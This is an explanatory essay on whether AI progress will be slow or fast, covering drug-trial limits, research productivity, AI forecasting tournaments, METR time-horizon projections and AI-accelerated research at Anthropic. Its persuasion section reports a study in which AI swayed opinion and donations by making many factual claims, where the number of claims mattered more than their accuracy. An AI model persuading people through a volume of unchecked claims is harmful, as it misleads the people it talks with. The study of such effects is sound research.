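In the essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that new knowledge about people often requires experiments on people, such as drug tests or changes in economic policy. They expect hard limits on how quickly AI can acquire such knowledge, because these experiments have social costs.

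Greater capability doesn't remove the need to collect data, as drug trials show. Suppose a disease kills 10% of patients within five years, and a new drug would cut that to 8%. Because deaths vary by chance, researchers need about 3,200 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual standard of evidence. They also have to wait five years for the results before they or an AI system can analyze them.

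Reasoning from mechanisms can also fail. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart-attack survivors drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats, because those heartbeats are associated with sudden death. In a controlled trial, patients taking either of two such drugs died more often than patients taking a placebo.

A better system could still reduce the number and size of trials. If one candidate drug in ten works, a company will run an average of ten trials for each success. A model that raised the share to three in ten would cut this to about 3.3. It might also allow smaller trials by identifying patients at higher risk. If 20% of the patients would die without the drug and 16% with it, the same proportional benefit, researchers would need only about 1,440 in each group. A blood test that reliably predicted survival could shorten the wait, but researchers would first have to show that it did so, and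 the heart drugs showed that an intermediate sign can be misleading.

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the AI Futures Project, which expects very fast progress, treats the limit as a question of data efficiency, or how much a system learns from each example. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop, but teenagers learn to drive in a few months. Future systems might learn at least as efficiently as teenagers do, and they could draw on the hundreds of millions of conversations people have with ChatGPT each day.

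This is a good reason not to assume that self-driving cars must develop slowly. It applies less to a new drug, because no existing record contains the effects of a molecule that nobody has taken. A model might infer some of those effects from similar molecules, but how well that could work is conjecture. The sample sizes, by contrast, follow from statistics once the researchers have assumed the death rates and chosen a standard of evidence.

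### Are ideas getting harder to find?

The economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb (2020) asked whether research yields less than it used to in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* They defined research productivity as

growth rate of output or performance / effective number of researchers

Bloom and colleagues estimated the number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wage of a highly skilled worker. Their best-known example is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a computer chip. By the time of the study, keeping up that pace took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. In the American economy as a whole, research effort had risen 23-fold since the 1930s without faster growth, and research productivity had fallen by a factor of 41, halving about every 13 years. They also found that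 research productivity had declined in work on crop yields and in medical research.

One objection is that the formula measures growth as a percentage. Suppose the same team raises a machine's output from 100 to 110 in one year and to 120 in the next. The team has added 10 both times, but the growth rate has fallen from 10% to 9.1%, so the formula shows a decline. The economist Thomas Philippon argues in *Additive Growth* (2022) that productivity in whole economies grows by roughly constant amounts rather than constant percentages. If so, a falling growth rate per researcher is partly a result of how Bloom and colleagues measured it, much as the choice of scale determines whether a capability index shows acceleration. The objection is weaker for chips, where the number of transistors did keep doubling and the industry spent more on each doubling.

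The figure for the whole economy also measures ideas only loosely. Economists infer it from the part of growth that labour and capital don't explain, but that part also reflects regulation, recessions and statistical errors. Output per researcher can also fall because researchers duplicate each other's work, even if discoveries are no harder to make. For example, if ten laboratories race to find the same drug, nine may add little.

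The decline has therefore been measured, though the measurement is disputed, and its cause is still conjecture. It also means that progress takes more and more research effort, not that any problem is unsolvable. If productivity halves every 13 years, a tenfold increase in research effort would make up for about 43 years of decline. AI might supply that effort in fields limited mainly by thinking, as its recent solutions to open problems in mathematics suggest. It would supply much less in fields where researchers spend most of their time waiting for trials.

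### Forecasting world events

Narayanan and Kapoor also made a testable prediction that AI won't be able to "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly when the humans work in teams with simple automated tools. They predicted the same for persuading people to act against their own self-interest. They reasoned that both tasks involve much unavoidable error and that skilled people are already near the limit of what is possible. In a September 2025 guide to the essay on their site, AI as Normal Technology, they wrote that their views aren't specific to language models, so the prediction should also cover later kinds of AI.

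A reader's comment on AI Snake Oil, the authors' site, cites results such as Turing's theorem in support of the prediction, arguing that people can study any attempt to anticipate them and change what they do. But the theorem rules out a method that is never wrong, and a good forecaster only has to be wrong less often than competing forecasters.

The argument from unavoidable error is better, as the Brier score shows. This common measure of forecast accuracy is the squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If an event has a 70% chance of happening, a forecaster who knows this will score 0.21 on average (0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7²). A forecaster who puts the chance at 60% will average 0.22. The error of ten percentage points adds only 0.01 to the average score, so a much more accurate forecaster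 may score only slightly better.

But even the most skilled humans may make errors that a more capable system could avoid. AI Futures Project points out that someone looking for the limit in 1980 would have chosen professional pundits, and someone in 2010 would have chosen individual superforecasters, the people with the best records in forecasting contests. Teams later did better than both. The group accepts that forecasting is a well-chosen example, with perhaps little room left for improvement.

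Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* tries to estimate how much forecasting could still improve. The blog post starts with a 2010 study by Daniel Reeves and co-authors, in which prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only 3% on sports and 6% on film revenues. But sports leagues work hard to keep their matches unpredictable, and professional forecasters on the website Metaculus improve on uninformed guesses by about three times as much as sports markets do. The post estimates, by analogy with past advances, including in chess, that the best possible AI would move a market price of 50% to between 54% and 62%, on average, for an event that later happened. The author concedes that some inputs are guesses.

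### The 2026 Metaculus Cup

On 5 September 2026, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that AIs also came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. In February, Metaculus (2026) had projected that AI would not overtake its professional forecasters until mid-2027.

The Cup is a fair test in some ways, since entrants forecast real events before they happened, so no model could have memorised the answers, and the human field included strong forecasters. But Narayanan and Kapoor singled out teams of trained people, while the Cup ranks individual entrants. Its questions also range beyond geopolitics.

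Luck also affects the rankings, because a Cup has only about fifty questions, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. If each question had a 70% chance of a "yes", a forecaster who put every one at 60% would beat a rival who correctly put them at 70% about one time in five. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) describes such tournaments as more like exhibitions than strict head-to-head competitions, although its author works with Preseen, a company whose AI came third in the spring Cup. But strong results from several companies over two seasons are hard to explain by luck alone.

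Some of the AIs' lead may come from effort. The same author estimates that a model can do in half an hour the research that would take him a week, and describes Preseen's agent reading Ethiopian election results in Amharic. Most people who enter a contest can't spend a week on each question, but a well-staffed team, the opponent in the original prediction, could.

ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI with superforecasters more directly. In July, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* announced that several systems had probably caught up. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts date from 2024 and that the models now answer different questions, so the comparison depends on statistical adjustment. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the outcome,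 but the objection is sound. In *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*, Good Judgment's Warren Hatch calls for a live competition, which would remove the problem.

For ForecastBench questions that come from prediction markets, models receive the market price and could do well by copying it. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) examined 527 forecasters on the leaderboard and found that none clearly beat the price after correcting for the number of tests. Without that correction, about 26 of the 527 would appear to succeed by chance at a 5% threshold.

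None of this refutes Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction yet, because a tie is consistent with their view that AI won't gain a meaningful lead. But their claim that people are near the limit has become harder to defend, since AI has roughly matched the best people and is still improving. AI may also remain weaker on questions that matter more for policy. Experts consulted for Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* thought AI was still behind top superforecasters at conditional forecasts, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash.

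A decisive test would give expert teams and AI systems several hundred new geopolitical questions, with the same deadline and the same simple tools for the teams. In the example above, where Brier scores differ by 0.01 on average, it would take about 320 questions to reduce the 95% margin of error to 0.01.

### Persuasion

The evidence on persuasion is stronger, but it addresses a different claim. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which people in Britain had a typed conversation about a policy with either an AI or a human persuader. Participants rated their agreement with the policy from 0 to 100 before and after. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had helped choose the issues and had about eight paid hours to prepare. The debaters moved opinion 8.3 points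 more than a neutral chat did, and AI moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters. AI also beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points.

The debaters then practised against the AI and saw what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They were slightly more persuasive after this coaching, but the gain was within the margin of error, and the AI stayed 4.1 points ahead. The lead disappeared when the researchers made the AI write about as briefly and slowly as a debater. Without that restriction, it wrote 294 words per message, compared with the debaters' 54, and replied in under a second.

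This result partly supports Narayanan and Kapoor's reasoning. Message for message, the AI was no more persuasive than a coached debater, as one would expect if experts were close to the limit of persuasive skill. But an advertiser or campaigner doesn't have to slow the AI down. Conversations with more factual claims were more persuasive, and the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. A system can therefore be more persuasive than people by making more arguments, even if each one is no better than theirs.

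Changing someone's opinion of a policy differs from making them act against their own interest. The final experiment comes closer to testing the latter, because participants could give up part of a £1 bonus. After talking to the AI, they donated 21 pence more to Save the Children than people who had a neutral chat. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the same charity increased donations by only about 7 pence. But someone who cares about children may be glad to have donated, and £1 is very little to lose.

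The effects also faded over time. Five to ten months after the policy conversations, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again and found that the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, while the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation after about four and a half months. All the persuaders were strangers communicating by text, so the results may not apply to a trusted friend or a salesperson talking face to face.

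A closer test of Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction would give participants £20 and have trained salespeople and AI systems try to talk them into a bet that would clearly lose money on average. The researchers would repay any losses at the end, but would not tell participants this beforehand. If the AI systems persuaded many more people than the salespeople did, the prediction would be wrong.

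## How far ahead can the gains be projected?

Unlike Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, most forecasts of AI progress have a deadline, and many extend a fitted trend. These usually start from METR's 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model succeeds at in half of its attempts. Faisal puts the current value at about 40 hours, a working week, for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026.

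If the horizon is h₀ today and doubles every d months, then after t months it will be

h = h₀ × 2^(t/d)

The published estimates of the doubling time are seven months, four months and, most recently, 3.6 months. Starting from 40 hours, and counting 2,000 hours as a working year, the three trends lead to these horizons:

| Doubling time | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
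| 7 months | 130 hours (3 weeks) | 430 hours (11 weeks) | 1,400 hours (8 months) |
| 4 months | 320 hours (8 weeks) | 2,600 hours (15 months) | 20,000 hours (10 years) |
| 3.6 months | 400 hours (10 weeks) | 4,100 hours (2 years) | 41,000 hours (20 years) |

Projections from the slowest and fastest trends differ by a factor of three after one year and by a factor of 29 after three years. Nobody could test the last figure in the table directly, because METR can't time a person on a task that takes 20 years.

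An error in the starting value matters less than an error in the growth rate. If the true horizon today is 20 or 80 hours instead of 40, every projected date moves by one doubling time, which is seven months at most. But the horizon reaches a full working year in May 2028 on the fastest trend and in December 2029, 19 months later, on the slowest.

### What the arithmetic assumes

A projection like this assumes that the trend continues, that METR's tasks stay representative as they get longer, and that success on them carries over to the problems people want solved.

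Past data can't establish that the trend will continue, because a curve that eventually levels off can look exponential at first. For example, a curve with a ceiling of 1,000 hours, an early doubling time of four months and a time horizon of 40 hours today would have been at 5.2 hours a year ago. A pure exponential with the same doubling time and the same horizon today would have been at 5.0 hours, and no measurement of time horizons is precise enough to distinguish the two. The first curve would reach 250 hours in one year and 730 in two, while the exponential would reach 320 and 2,600. METR explains that fitting a levelling-off curve to early data alone is little help, since small differences in the data produce very different ceilings.

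The tasks are also changing. METR's November version added longer and more open-ended ones but still leaves a great deal out. Marcus points out in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a time horizon measured on software tasks doesn't show whether a model could watch a two-hour film that nobody has seen and discuss the plot sensibly.

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) tried to extend the method to areas such as self-driving and computer use, though it describes most of the data for these areas as less robust. If horizons in another field are 50 times shorter but double just as often, that field is 5.6 doublings behind, or nearly two years if each doubling takes four months. If its horizons double only every seven months while the leading field's still double every four, the gap grows from 50-fold to about 120-fold within a year.

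The weakest of the three assumptions is that gains on tests carry over to real problems. METR's *Notes*, a list of research updates, reports that project maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written software fixes that pass the tests in SWE-bench Verified. If the same were true of longer tasks, a model that passed the tests half the time would produce an acceptable change only about a quarter of the time.

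On OpenAI's own research tasks, the 50% horizon was roughly 2.2 hours in October and doubling about every five months. Extending that trend for a year gives about 12 hours, compared with 320 hours on the benchmark trend. Naam acknowledges that exponential growth can close such gaps, since even a 100-fold difference is only about seven doublings. But he thinks the gap is widening, and it would nearly double in a year if benchmark horizons doubled every 3.6 months and those on real tasks every five.

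### How earlier forecasts turned out

In 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, had professional forecasters predict scores on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems for school students. The best model at the time scored about 7%. The forecasters expected about 13% by June 2022 and about 50% in 2025, but a Google model reached 50% in June 2022. They also underestimated progress on MMLU. They overestimated progress on only one benchmark, which tested whether image classifiers could withstand deliberately altered pictures.

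In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median superforecaster expected an AI system to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the median expert expected 2030. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal score in July 2025. The institute wrote in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert on its current panel is still substantially underestimating progress.

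People who follow the trends closely have also underestimated progress, though by less. In January 2026, when the longest measured horizon was about five hours, Cotra forecast that it would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20% chance of exceeding 40. By March she thought her forecast was much too conservative, and by September GPT-6 Astra had reached about 40 hours. Her forecast implied that the horizon would double every six months, or slightly faster, from the release of the five-hour model, Claude Opus 4.5, in late November 2025. Going by these rounded horizons, it actually doubled about every three months.

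*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, mostly erred in the other direction, by overestimating progress. The project graded its 2025 predictions in early 2026 and found that quantitative measures were moving at very roughly 65% of the predicted pace. Most of its qualitative predictions were on schedule. According to Naam, the original scenario had AI completing months-long software tasks by late 2026 and overestimated the length of real research tasks by a factor of more than 100.

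But the same scenario may have underestimated how soon AI would speed up AI research. 80,000 Hours points out that in the scenario, research doesn't reach twice its normal speed until early 2027, and METR now thinks Anthropic reached about that point in October 2026.

Forecasts of benchmark scores have usually been too low. Once a benchmark becomes well known, developers work on it directly, and a forecaster who extrapolates from the slow early progress will miss the speedup. Forecasts about whole jobs have more often been too high, though this pattern is less certain because few predictions about jobs are precise enough to score. In 2016, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten, but hospitals are still training them.

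### Reasons to expect a slowdown

Developers have tripled or quadrupled training computation each year, which they can't do indefinitely. Better chips cover part of the increase, but electricity use and spending still rise quickly. A developer that used one gigawatt today and tripled its use every year would need 81 gigawatts after four years, about a sixth of current average US electricity consumption.

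Revenue has kept up so far. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd calculates that the combined revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at a rate of 8-fold a year when he wrote in 2026. That rate can't last long either. Revenue of $100 billion growing 8-fold a year would pass $50 trillion in three years and exceed world economic output in the fourth.

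Part of the recent speed-up may also be temporary. Epoch AI attributes the acceleration in its measures to reasoning models, which developers train with reinforcement learning. If reinforcement learning takes up only 1% of a developer's training computation and total computation grows fourfold a year, the developer can increase reinforcement learning 40-fold a year for two years by shifting computation from other training. By then it takes up all the computation and can grow only fourfold a year. Marcus suspects that much of the recent improvement came from adding tools such as code interpreters and programs that verify answers. A developer that has already added good tools has less to gain from adding more.

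Reinforcement learning also needs practice tasks that a program can mark and that the model sometimes solves. Providing these takes more time and labor as horizons grow. If a model works five times as fast as a person, one attempt at a 400-hour task takes 80 hours, so the developer waits more than three days for each mark. People also have to write the tasks and check that the marking is sound. Marks for partial progress would help, but someone has to decide what counts as progress.

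### Reasons to expect faster progress

AI could offset these limits by speeding up the research that improves it. Whether progress then keeps accelerating depends on how much each generation of models speeds up that research and how much harder the next improvement is to find.

Suppose one generation of AI systems takes 12 months to develop, and each new generation cuts the time needed for a given amount of research by 20%. If every generation takes the same amount of research, the next one arrives after 9.6 months, the one after that takes another 7.7, and so on. If each generation takes 25% more research than the one before, the two effects cancel (0.8 × 1.25 = 1) and every generation takes 12 months. If each takes 40% more, development time grows by 12% per generation, even though AI is helping more each time.

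METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (5 November 2026) is the most detailed outside study of whether such a loop has started. METR's staff worked with Anthropic's internal data for 11 weeks. In the passages thezvi quotes, the report lists scores for unreleased models, figures on training computation and algorithmic efficiency, and about 15 interviews with key staff.

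One estimate is that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could plausibly be closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

The main published evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. It has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The estimate depends partly on models the public can't use. Anthropic had earlier reported 1.7, and Infobae says METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three such models between July and October.

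METR's best guess, which it calls very uncertain, is that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. If Anthropic's pace doubled, for example, it would be only about 1.2 times the old pace without AI's help. METR is confident that faster growth in training computation wasn't the cause. According to 80,000 Hours, a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration, but METR doesn't think they explain how long it has lasted. The timing also fits AI as a cause, since the acceleration began around when Claude became able to write code by itself for hours.

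Staff told METR in informal polls that the latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive on average. METR treats this as very weak evidence. People answered with little thought, and a researcher who writes code 12 times as fast may still have to wait for the same experiments to finish.

### How much of the study can outsiders check?

Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. thezvi reports that this included the analysis of possible bottlenecks. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepts that the redactions make the work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he says the details were redacted because they are commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to speed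 up.

According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, AI companies give METR access and free use of their models. METR doesn't accept payment from them, so it has little financial reason to exaggerate, but readers still have to trust its judgment. METR also says much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the argument.

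The index leaves out work that is hard to grade, which could make the acceleration look broader than it is. The acceleration could also look larger than it is if Anthropic's progress was unusually slow in the comparison period. Test scores can also understate progress. According to 80,000 Hours, improvement in AI's scores on mathematics tests hasn't sped up much, even though AI began solving famous open problems in the same period.

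Toby Ord, by contrast, attributes part of the index's recent rise to the much larger training run behind Claude Mythos, since a larger run usually brings a one-time jump. He calculates that without the jump, the pace is only about 1.4 times the old one. Suppose the index used to rise 10 points a year and rose 19 in the past year. If 5 of those points came from the larger run, the underlying rise was 14, or 1.4 times the old one.

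METR repeated its analysis with other statistical methods, with other benchmarks and with certain models left out, and nearly always got about two. But dropping Mythos alone wouldn't fully answer Ord, because later models may also have benefited from the larger training run. thezvi's reply is better. He concedes that the public models are consistent with a single jump, but argues that the newer internal models kept improving quickly after it. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, adds that METR relied mainly on other evidence, but Anthropic redacted it, so outsiders can't evaluate that defence.

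Another explanation, from the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano as summarised by Naam, is that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to account for much of the acceleration, so it is unclear how much came from AI. This doesn't necessarily contradict METR, which ruled out only faster growth in training computation, since companies can also spend more on staff, experiments and running AI agents. Spending on agents fits both explanations because it is both an input and a way of using AI for research. To separate the two, an analyst would need to know how much progress the same money would have bought without agents.

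Other companies' results suggest that Anthropic accelerated partly because it was catching up. Since August 2025, OpenAI's internal version of Epoch's index has risen only about 17% faster than Epoch's own index has since late 2024, though the two periods overlap, which makes any acceleration look smaller. However, the economist Karthik Tadepalli, who expected to cast doubt on METR's result, was convinced by it after checking it against public data.

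Anthropic's progress on verifiable tasks has very probably sped up, by a factor of 1.4 to 2 if either Ord or METR is right. The 80% figure is much less certain. METR also found no sign that computation, data or a lack of new algorithms would stop progress in the next 12 months, but its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the study. The limits on power and money apply mostly after that, so progress could easily speed up in 2027 and slow down a few years later.

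### Current forecasts and what they predict

The best-known forecasts concern different milestones:

| Forecast | Milestone | Median date | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, spring 2026 | AI outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050 | It happens before 2100 |
| The institute's superforecasters, spring 2026 | The same | 2047 | The same |
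| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI: one system passes a set of language, exam and video-game tests | August 2028 | None |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | General AI: one system passes a long conversation test and harder exams, and can assemble a model car | October 2032 | None |
| Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, April 2026 | An AI company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI to program | Mid-2028 | None |

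The institute's dates are earlier than they would otherwise be because they assume that most of the panel will agree that such AI exists before 2100. The median expert gives this an 80% chance. Half of that 80% falls before 2050, so the overall chance by 2050 is about 40%.

The forecasts from Kokotajlo and the institute's experts are 22 years apart, but both could be right. An AI system that can replace programmers might still be worse than a good lawyer or manager, perhaps for a long time. They disagree about how long that period would last. Kokotajlo expects it to be short because he expects automated programming to speed up the rest of AI research.

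Definitions explain less of the gap between the institute and Metaculus. The Metaculus median is 18 years earlier, even though its definition of general AI includes assembling a physical model, which the institute doesn't require. The institute's standard is harder in another way, because it compares AI with some of the best people in every office occupation. The definitions therefore explain some of the gap, but probably not all 18 years. The panel has tended to underestimate progress on benchmarks, which is a reason to suspect that its dates are too late, though outperforming people in every occupation requires much more than passing a benchmark.

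These forecasts came before METR's study, which changed some people's minds. Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. He now says the study substantially raised his estimate of the chance of superintelligence within one or two years. Shlegeris puts the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three. A slower forecast, published in METR's *Notes* in February 2026, uses a simple eight-parameter model and predicts that AI will do 99% of AI research and development in about 2032.

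The choice of curve can matter as much for projecting Claude's share of AI research as it does for time horizons. thezvi quotes an extrapolation by Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and plausibly does nearly all of it by the end of that year. 80,000 Hours puts Claude's share of the research at almost none early in 2026 and about a quarter in August. If the share was 1% in February and 25% in August, a straight line reaches 50% in February 2027 and 100% in March 2028. A logistic curve through the same two points reaches 50% in October 2026 and 90% by early February 2027.

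Some disputes would disappear if people agreed on what their terms mean. Anthropic had promised stronger precautions if its progress sped up by a factor of 2, and in August it reported a speedup of "less than a factor of 2". METR got 1.97 from the private data and said that the public report understated the acceleration. Since 1.97 is less than 2, the dispute was partly about what readers would take Anthropic's phrase to mean. Anthropic has since said in a stock-market filing that it has reached that level.

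Settling the disagreements about facts requires a question that both sides can answer in advance. OpenAI could fix a set of its two- to four-hour research tasks and ask forecasters when agents will complete 80% of them without help. If the log-odds of success keep rising as fast as they did between March and October, the success rate will reach 80% in about August or September 2027. Forecasters would pick an earlier date if they expect AI to accelerate its own development, or a later one if they expect progress on real work to slow.
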